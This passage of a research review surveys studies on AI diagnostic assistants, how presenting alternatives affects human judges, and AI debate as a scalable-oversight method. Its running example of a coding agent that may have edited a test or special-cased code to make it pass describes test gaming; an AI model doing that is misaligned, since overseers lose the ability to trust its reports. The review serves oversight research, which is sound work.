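These results do not show how much the challenger contributed, because the comparison with the simple prompt introduces all five roles at once. Nori and colleagues also tested five variants of MAI-DxO, but these differed in the permitted actions, the budget and the number of panels, so they do not isolate the challenger either. Their evidence for the challenger comes from reading cases in which MAI-DxO and plain o3 disagreed. They found that MAI-DxO often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction, while o3 seemed to stay with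 its first impression, and they credit this difference to the running list and the challenger together.

The paper's main example depends more on the list of hypotheses than on the challenger. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and gave a wrong diagnosis. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised possible exposure to a toxin in the hospital, and the panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. A fair test of the challenger would run the panel with and without that role, on the same cases and budget.

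Microsoft published updated results for its diagnostic AI tool in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the tool correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the *NEJM* cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

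A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives 22 per cent for physicians working without references. It also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals would refer such difficult cases to specialists or teams. A study with real patients has begun at a Boston hospital.

In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yeşil argues that the underlying models still account for most of MAI-DxO's performance. The small difference between o3 and MAI-DxO in the earlier study supports this. Asking an assistant to challenge its leading explanation may well help an overseer, but MAI-DxO's headline accuracy is weak evidence that it does.

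### Whether people and models miss different diagnoses

A second opinion is most useful when its source has different blind spots. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases with more than 40,000 differential diagnoses from physicians. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave up to five diagnoses per case.

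To combine the lists, the researchers matched each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives synonyms the same code. A diagnosis earned one point for each list that ranked it first, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and lists from more accurate sources counted more. For example, suppose a physician lists a lung clot and then pneumonia, while a model lists pneumonia and then heart failure. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 1.5, the clot 1 and heart failure 0.5.

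Groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The models missed the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases a model missed, usually in first place. The physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and the models listed it in 31 to 51 per cent of those.

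People and models therefore make different errors, but not independent ones. The model that missed the fewest diagnoses missed 34 per cent, and a physician found 30 per cent of these, so both missed the diagnosis in about 24 per cent of all cases. If the model's misses had been independent of the physicians', who missed 49 per cent, both would have missed only 17 per cent. The overlap is larger probably because some cases are hard for everyone. Even so, an overseer who read both lists would have missed the right diagnosis in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent from the model's list alone.

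Combining several models' diagnoses also improved accuracy. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), the average top-5 accuracy was 59.0 per cent for one model, 69.1 for two, 75.3 for three and 78.0 for four. Each combined score counted only the first five diagnoses, so the improvement did not come from counting more of them. Part of it may have come from larger groups being more likely to include a strong model.

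Zöller and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Their combination of five models had higher top-5 accuracy than any single model, although its top-1 accuracy only matched the best model's. This is a better reason to consult several models than the similarity scores for research ideas, because top-5 accuracy measures how often the right answer appears. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may share more blind spots.

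### Which studies measured distinctness

None of these studies reports the number of distinct hypotheses in a list as its main result. Some accounted for synonyms, but mostly to decide whether an entry matched the right answer.

| Study | Main measures | Treatment of differences between entries |
|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | Inclusion, rank, appropriateness and comprehensiveness | Not measured directly |
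| Chan and colleagues | Inclusion, rank and length | Not measured; treated length as a sign of diversity |
| Rao and colleagues | Agreement with an answer key | Not measured; the options were fixed |
| Hirosawa and colleagues | Support for each entry | Not measured |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Reviewers' ratings of insight and reasoning | Compared advice with the notes, not entries with one another |
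| Nori and colleagues | Final diagnosis and cost | Not measured directly |
| Zöller and colleagues | Inclusion and rank | Merged synonyms before combining lists |

Zöller and colleagues' coding comes closest, because it counts two names for one disease only once. It would still count a disease and its subtype separately, since they have different codes. For a direct measure, clinicians would have to compare every pair of entries within each list. McDuff and colleagues have published their lists as supplementary data, so someone could do this without running another trial. A random sample of 30 ten-entry lists would require 1,350 comparisons.

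## Presenting alternatives so that a person weighs them

An overseer can read the right hypothesis on an assistant's list and still pass over it, as some clinicians in the AMIE trial must have done. Several experiments have varied how an assistant presents its answers, and their results give some guidance on how to get people to consider more than the first entry.

### Five diagnoses or one argument

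Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in their own answers. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's answer in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

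| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (points) | GPT-4's own accuracy (per cent) | Radiologists who repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 | 75 | 25 to 31 |
| List of five | +2.5 | 65 (first entry), 80 (any entry) | 63 to 80 |
| Step-by-step argument | +12.2 | 80 | 30 |

In the last column, the lower end of each range is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct but its diagnosis was wrong. For the lists, the column includes only the first entry. Only the step-by-step arguments raised accuracy significantly.

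The right diagnosis came first on 13 of the 20 lists and second on three, and was missing from four. Across the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, most of the radiologists gave that entry as their diagnosis, even though the right one was second on the list in three of those cases.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages physicians from thinking of others, as in the experiments with fault trees. That could explain the four cases in which the list omitted the correct diagnosis, but not why people preferred a wrong diagnosis listed first to a correct one listed second. The amount of reasoning given for each diagnosis may matter more, because a radiologist has little chance of finding a flaw in a very short explanation. The lists averaged 209 words, or about 42 per diagnosis, while the arguments averaged 189 words on a single diagnosis. The trial changed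 the number of diagnoses and the amount of reasoning for each together, so it cannot separate the two effects.

### Confounds in the radiology trial

The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only seven cases for the lists, five for the single diagnoses and four for the arguments, so one tempting mistake could change any of them considerably. The figures also count every radiologist who gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4, including any who would have made that mistake without help.

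GPT-4's advice was also better in some formats than in others. Someone who always copied it would have scored 80 per cent with the arguments and 65 per cent with the first entries on the lists. That 15-point gap is larger than the 9.7-point difference between the two groups of radiologists, so better advice could explain all of that difference. The arguments still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. However, the study normally counted a list as correct if any of its five entries was right. If the adjustment did the same, it didn't account for the first entries being wrong more often than the arguments.

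The researchers also separately analysed the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right, or both wrong, in every format. Accuracy in these cases was 95.8 per cent with lists, 94.0 with arguments, 89.6 with single diagnoses and 77.6 without AI, so the arguments had no advantage over the lists.

Those percentages fit a set of eight cases, and GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all of them. The 30 radiologists who saw lists made only ten mistakes in their 240 answers. If one list had started with a wrong diagnosis and 63 per cent of the group had followed it, that case alone would have produced 19 mistakes. The matched analysis therefore suggests that format matters little when the model is right, but it cannot show the effect of format when the model is wrong.

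The GPT-4 version tested dates from February 2024. Current models make fewer diagnostic errors, and Spitzer and colleagues think that lists may work better with more accurate models. Lists did better in the AMIE trial, but the clinicians there had to write their own lists, while the radiologists had to choose one answer. An assistant's list can help people include a diagnosis in their own list without helping them choose it as their answer.

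### Errors planted in the advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues avoided the problem of having few wrong cases by creating the errors themselves. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received the original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

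Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. With the original advice, physicians scored 84.9 per cent on average, and their top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases. With the flawed advice, those figures were 73.3 and 76.1 per cent. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, top-choice accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 percentage points, twice the difference across all cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups used it, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

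Every physician had the training and could see AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice is worse than none. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an earlier American study, by Jabbour and colleagues, that did include an unaided baseline. In that study, the accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the AI had used did little to help.

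Bihorac also gives an example of a planted error. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The advice suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case file. A physician could have caught the error by looking for the test. An overseer needs to be able to check an assistant's evidence the same way, so each item should come with its location, such as a line in a log.

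### Hiding the assistant's favourite

If people follow the first entry because it is first, shuffling the list should help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found signs that people do this even with lists of two. For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people the model's two top-ranked answers with a brief explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 per cent.

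The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Participants tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three candidate answers to each question, each with a short rationale. Raters saw the answers in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence, which removed the most obvious cues to which answer the model ranked highest. The 3,957 questions resembled oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan.

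Hiding the ranking was not enough. When the model's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one on the deception questions. On questions about which of two AI replies a person had preferred, 16 per cent did. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

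Raters could probably tell from the rationales which verdict Sonnet favoured. In one conversation, an AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct verdict was "deceptive", which all three unassisted raters chose. Sonnet's rationale for the wrong verdict stated flatly that the AI had been truthful, while its rationale for the correct one began "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw these rationales chose the wrong verdict.

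The effect on overall accuracy was small, which could hide the problem from anyone who measured only that. When three raters voted on each question, their accuracy was 62.5 per cent unassisted and 61.7 per cent with the candidates. It rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right when it answered alone. On those it got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, a loss of 16.1 points. If p is the share of questions the model gets right, the net effect is

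7.3p − 16.1(1 − p)

The net effect is zero when p is about 69 per cent. Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent, so it was slightly negative. If the two effects stayed the same, a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would raise overall accuracy by 5 points, even though the raters would still be worse at catching its mistakes. An overseer checks in order to catch those mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the share of correct verdicts fell from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent.

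However, Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so differences between the raters may explain part of the effect. Sonnet also wrote its candidates without web search, although it could search when answering some of the factual questions alone. On one set of those questions, the raters' accuracy fell by 26.3 points.

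### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also withhold its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact-checking. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI searched the web for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Of ten groups of about 72 raters, one had no help and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The table compares six of these formats with having no help.

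| What the raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
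| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Search results with quotations were the only format that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. When the AI was right, raters who saw the quotations were correct 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy more when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the benefit.

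The evidence for a gain in overall accuracy is modest. The p-value was 0.023, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006. A follow-up with more raters combined their majority verdicts on the uncertain sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest. The combined verdicts were right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent in an earlier round with unassisted raters. But the raters came from the same pool and had become more practised. In a later round with unassisted raters, the combined verdicts were right 90.3 per cent of the time, so practice may explain much of the gain.

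The quotations no longer helped in that later round, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence significantly reduced accuracy. Withholding the verdict therefore seems a sensible precaution, but an overseer who already knows the work well may gain little from the evidence.

The format with two opposing cases directly tests giving people arguments for and against a claim. One case argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, each with its own evidence and reasoning. Raters given both cases did no better than those without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters given both cases may have ignored them.

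An earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that argued both sides. Jain and colleagues report that these explanations made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers but also less likely to accept right ones. Opposing arguments can cancel out, giving the reader more to read without helping them decide. Debates in which each side can answer the other may work differently.

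### Miller's proposal

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a form of decision support called evaluative AI. The assistant gives evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, and the person weighs the evidence. In the coding case, an overseer could ask for the evidence for and against the hypothesis that the agent edited the test, then ask the same about an intermittent failure.

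Shi and colleagues list evaluative AI among the approaches that work better than ordinary explanations, but they cite only Miller's proposal as support. The experiments above tested parts of that proposal. In the fact-checking study, raters saw quotations without a recommendation, but the AI had not sorted them by hypothesis. The opposing cases covered both sides, but each came with its own verdict. The raters did not choose which hypotheses to examine in either format.

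A trial with medical students in China, which Bihorac also describes, tested a related idea. One AI gave answers on request, and another gave none but asked the students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access to the tools, the students diagnosed one difficult case. The correct diagnosis was reached by 24.6 per cent of those who had started with the questioning AI, 14.4 per cent of those who could ask for answers from the start, and 9 per cent of those who had no AI. The analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students, and it measured what they had learned rather than how well they made decisions while using the AI. The result is a reason to try questions in place of recommendations, but it supports Miller's proposal only indirectly.

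### Who gives a view first

An overseer who writes down an explanation before seeing the assistant's list has an independent judgement to compare with it. But people may then cling to their first idea, as the clinicians using AMIE perhaps did. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which diagnostic suggestions made general practitioners more accurate when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect when given afterwards.

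In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had seventy American clinicians work through written cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The AI then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. According to Bihorac, average reasoning scores were 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

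The order had a much larger effect on what the AI wrote. In 58 exchanges that the researchers examined after the trial, the AI's answer contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3 per cent when the AI went first. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* gives similar results for recommended next steps, which overlapped completely in 52 per cent of cases when the clinician went first and 24 per cent when the AI did. The AI had instructions to reason independently, so telling an assistant to ignore the overseer's view is unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

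These figures suggest the AI anchored on the clinician's list, but they do not show that its list became narrower. An answer that repeated the clinician's three diagnoses and added four new ones would also count as complete overlap. To measure narrowing, someone would have to count the distinct diagnoses the AI added in each order.

Copying makes agreement misleading even without narrowing. Suppose an overseer lists three hypotheses and an assistant lists five. If the lists share one hypothesis, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 3 × 5 ÷ 1 = 15, so many are probably missing. If the assistant has seen the overseer's list and repeats all three, the estimate falls to 3 × 5 ÷ 3 = 5, which suggests nothing is missing. An overseer who relied on that estimate would be treating their own ideas as independent confirmation.

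The simplest protection is for the overseer to write a short list of hypotheses and keep it out of the conversation until the assistant has finished its own. Bihorac recommends that hospitals buying a diagnostic tool test it in a similar way, with the physician and the AI each recording an impression before seeing the other's. This keeps the two views independent but may not make the final decision more accurate. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds alongside an AI that grew less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

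### Laying out the list

Together, these experiments support some choices about how to lay out an overseer's list, though none of them tested a complete layout. The table below applies those choices to the coding case, using invented evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test edited | The change log lists an edit to the test file (line 12) | The agent's note describes the edit as formatting only (line 13) | Compare the two versions |
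| Code special-cased | The new code contains one of the test's input values (line 48) | The old code used the same value as a default (line 31) | Run the new code on fresh inputs |
| Bug fixed | The agent changed the function named in the original error (line 40) | No other test covers that function | Run the new code on fresh inputs |
| Failure intermittent | The test depends on a network connection (line 7) | The test failed on all of its last 12 runs | Run the old code a hundred times |
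| None of these | The log does not give the number of tests that ran | The overall result was a pass | Read the complete log |

The entries run from the easiest to check to the hardest, not from the most to the least probable, so first place does not suggest the assistant's favourite. The wording should not reveal the favourite either, so every entry needs the same fields, about the same length and equally direct language. An instruction such as "state each piece of evidence as an observation, and do not say how convincing it is" should remove phrases like "one could argue".

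The assistant's probabilities are still useful because they help the overseer decide which checks are worth doing. The assistant can give them after the overseer has read the evidence and recorded a view. Waiting may keep the probabilities from influencing how the overseer reads the evidence, although no experiment covered here tested that.

The number of hypotheses to list depends on what the later ones add. In the radiology trial, the third, fourth and fifth diagnoses were never correct, so lists of two would have contained the right answer just as often. In a fifth of cases, the right answer was not among the five. A fixed length is therefore a poor rule, and the overseer should include every hypothesis that is still plausible, plus "none of these". If that makes the list too long to read carefully, the overseer can group hypotheses that need the same check and separate them only if the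 result requires it.

A conformal prediction set also varies in length, because it includes more candidates when the assistant's probabilities are spread more evenly. All the lists in these experiments had a fixed maximum of two, three or five entries, so the experiments do not show whether people treat a longer set as a sign of uncertainty. Ordering the set by probability could also lead people to favour the first entry again.

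The evidence should include at least one item on each side if the record contains any, and "none found" if it doesn't, so that the assistant has no reason to invent one. In the table, the agent's note is weak evidence against the hypothesis that the test was edited, because the agent wrote the note. The line number lets the overseer see where the claim came from and give it less weight. Comparing the two versions of the file would then take a minute, and the result would be better evidence than any wording on the list.

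## Debate between AI systems as a source of alternatives

A debater wins by showing the judge what its opponent left out, so debate might produce alternatives that an assistant would omit from a list. Most experiments cannot test this, because the researchers supplied the alternatives themselves.

### How debate is meant to work

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information; that system wins and the other loses. The game is mainly a way to train models. Over many rounds, the reward for winning should teach both systems to open with an answer that no opponent can beat. After training, a user needs only that opening answer.

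The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says that it shows a dog, and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be visible at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar now needs another lie that fits everything said so far, while the honest debater only has to keep describing the picture. If they disagree about a single pixel, the honest debater can reveal it to the judge.

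A debate could work as intended and still leave an overseer with only one hypothesis. The two debaters may give the same answer, and they will if training has taught both to find the best one. Each debate also follows a single line of argument rather than trying to list every alternative, and a debater who abandons its answer for a new one should lose. In the holiday example, the debater who opened with Alaska cannot switch to Hawaii after hearing the case for Bali.

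Irving and colleagues tested a small version of the game with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. The researchers then had two debaters choose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the researchers counted a loss if any of the nine wrong digits could have beaten the right one. When the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent. In every game, the researchers assigned the right digit to one of the debaters.

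### Choosing an answer and finding one

Let c be the probability that at least one of the answers given to the judge is right, and s the probability that the judge picks a right answer when there is one. The judge then picks a right answer with probability c × s. An experiment that supplies two answers, one of them right, sets c to 1 and measures only s, but an overseer who wants alternatives also needs to know c. If s is 80 per cent but the debaters find the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, the judge will pick it in 48 per cent of cases.

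The main formats differ in who supplies the answers.

| Format | Source of the answers | Can every answer be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned debate | Researchers give each debater one of two answers | No |
| Open debate | One debater chooses between two supplied answers, and the other defends the one left over | No |
| Generative debate | Each debater writes its own answer | Yes |
| Proposer and critic | One system writes an answer, and another agrees or disagrees with it | Yes |

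Consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer, also comes in assigned and open forms. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for the assigned form, in which the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will then be right half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it prefers, so the same judge will be right as often as the consultant is. Open consultancy is therefore a harder baseline for debate to beat, and a fairer one for an overseer whose assistant is not trying to mislead.

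*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known debate experiments with language models, which date from 2024. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read, and found that debate helped both people and weaker models to pick the right answer. Some of that benefit probably came from the debaters quoting the hidden text. Kenton and colleagues also used tasks on which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. In both studies the judge chose between supplied answers that included the right one, so neither study tested whether models can find the right answer themselves.

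### People who judge assigned sides

In newer experiments, from October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested how well people choose. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had three turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance.

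The study had 507 participants across five experiments. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. This group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of the rise may only reflect people answering a second time. After the debate, the group was 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the margin of error for groups this size is about 15 points either way. Other participants read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after the reading, before any discussion, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These results are fair evidence that debate helps people choose, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

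People were right more often when they were confident in their verdict after a debate. Overall, 61.3 per cent of verdicts were right, compared with 74.0 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer who is still unsure after reading a debate should therefore treat the question as open.

Results for models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this may be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned many of the facts in training, so a debate had little to add. That would explain the small gains but not Gemma's large drop.

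To keep the two sides distinct, Carro and colleagues also required each debater to follow a set line of argument, consistent with a broader true or false belief about the topic. For example, one debater defended the false statement that US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s concentrated on exploratory research, and had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. They added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position, leaving the judge to choose between paraphrases. So the experiment shows what people do with two hypotheses that researchers have made distinct.

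### Debaters who write their own answers

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on generative debate, which comes closer to an overseer's situation. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, and a program could check every answer. Either two copies of the stronger model each wrote and defended an answer, or one copy wrote an answer and a critic responded to it. When there were two answers, the judge could accept both, one or neither. In the matching consultancies, the models defended their answers without responding to anyone.

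In 11 of 16 conditions, judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy. They were equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. The worst result came from GPT-5-mini's programming answers. The table gives percentages for the version with two answers.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Correct verdicts when both answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers and a debate | 90 | 11 |
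| Two answers, each with a separate defence | 39 | 62 |
| Two answers alone | 30 | – |

Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one must be right. Their preliminary data also suggest that judges were too ready to accept both answers. This is easy to overlook when the debaters are good. GPT-5-mini's two programming answers were both right in 82 per cent of rounds, so a judge who accepted everything would still score respectably on average but miss every round in which both were wrong.

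In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw only the answers as when they also saw arguments. In the programming test, adding the debate changed 21 per cent of verdicts, and 76 per cent of those changes were for the worse. Judges still did better with the stronger model's answers than when they solved the problems alone, so the alternatives themselves helped them, rather than the argument about which was better.

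A judge also needs the debaters to give different answers. Two copies of one model may propose the same solution or make the same mistake, and the accuracy of the judge's verdicts does not measure how often this happens.

The debates also brought out possible problems with the tasks themselves, a benefit the accuracy figures do not measure. Debaters who examined each other's programs often disagreed about what the task meant or whether its tests were sound. Such problems seldom came up when they defended their programs separately. Elasky and Nakasako then checked the benchmark and found broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Neither debater had proposed "the test is faulty" as an answer, but their dispute pointed to it. In the coding case, that would be a new hypothesis, since none of the six explanations is that the test was wrong from the start. An overseer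 may learn more from a debate by reading it for the points in dispute and ignoring who won.

Irving and colleagues anticipated the case in which neither debater knows the answer. They proposed that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can defend that admission against its opponent. It is hard to set the reward so that debaters do not plead ignorance every time. An overseer can get some of the same protection by including a "none of these" entry in the list of hypotheses.

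### One answer and one critic

The same researchers obtained better results three months later. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes an answer and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. The judge then labels the answer right or wrong. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

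The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives a low score to a judge who accepts every answer, even when most answers are right. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judge caught with the share of its "wrong" verdicts that were correct, and the score for right answers works the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its F1 is 0.89 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

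The table shows the change in macro-F1 from debate, in percentage points. It also shows, based on a review of the transcripts, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judges who checked, with consultancy and with debate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
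| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The range for Qwen3.5-122B reflects two prompts for the judge. In the three pairings that improved, judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers, accepting 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of them.

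Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The two judges that did not improve tended to summarise the objection as testimony. Both conditions were present in the three pairings that improved and both were absent in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

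*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by the same researchers (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), also covers mathematics and emphasises a simpler condition: the judge must be above a certain level of capability. The programming results fit this too. Working alone, the three programming judges could solve 65, 59 and 52 per cent of the problems, and only the best one gained from debate. A judge may need that capability to check an objection. Five pairings are too few to rule out any of these explanations.

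Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who also read the rebuttals. In the pairings that improved, the two versions led to the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On the programming tasks, the researchers also replaced the critic with a second consultant, to match the extra computing. In the pairing that had improved with a critic, judges still did worse with the second consultant.

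This is useful to an overseer because a single critique is easy to get. In the coding case, the overseer could give a second assistant the log and the claim that the agent fixed the bug, and ask whether it agrees and what evidence would show the claim to be false. If the second assistant replies that line 12 records an edit to the test file, the overseer should look at line 12 rather than just repeat the objection in a summary, as the two unsuccessful judges did.

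A critic can show that an answer is wrong without supplying a better one. The critics in this study judged the proposer's answer and did not have to write their own. On the visual puzzles, some objections included an alternative rule that fitted the examples, while others only showed where the proposer's rule failed. Both kinds counted as equally successful. An overseer who needs a rival hypothesis should ask for one explicitly.

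### Confirmation bias in judges

Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might open with a false statement that the judge already believed. A single debate explores only one line of argument, and the rebuttal may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Their suggested remedies included a majority vote among several judges. Carro and colleagues' data give this remedy some support. When they combined people's verdicts in small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Accuracy did not improve further when people discussed their verdicts.

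Knowing the AI's own answer can create another bias. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four. Before that conversation, half of them read an argument the model had written for each possible answer.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Final accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone. However, people who had read the arguments were less swayed by the model. On average, someone who began at even odds would have ended up giving the model's answer a probability of about 74 per cent with the arguments and 83 per cent without them. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but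 this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

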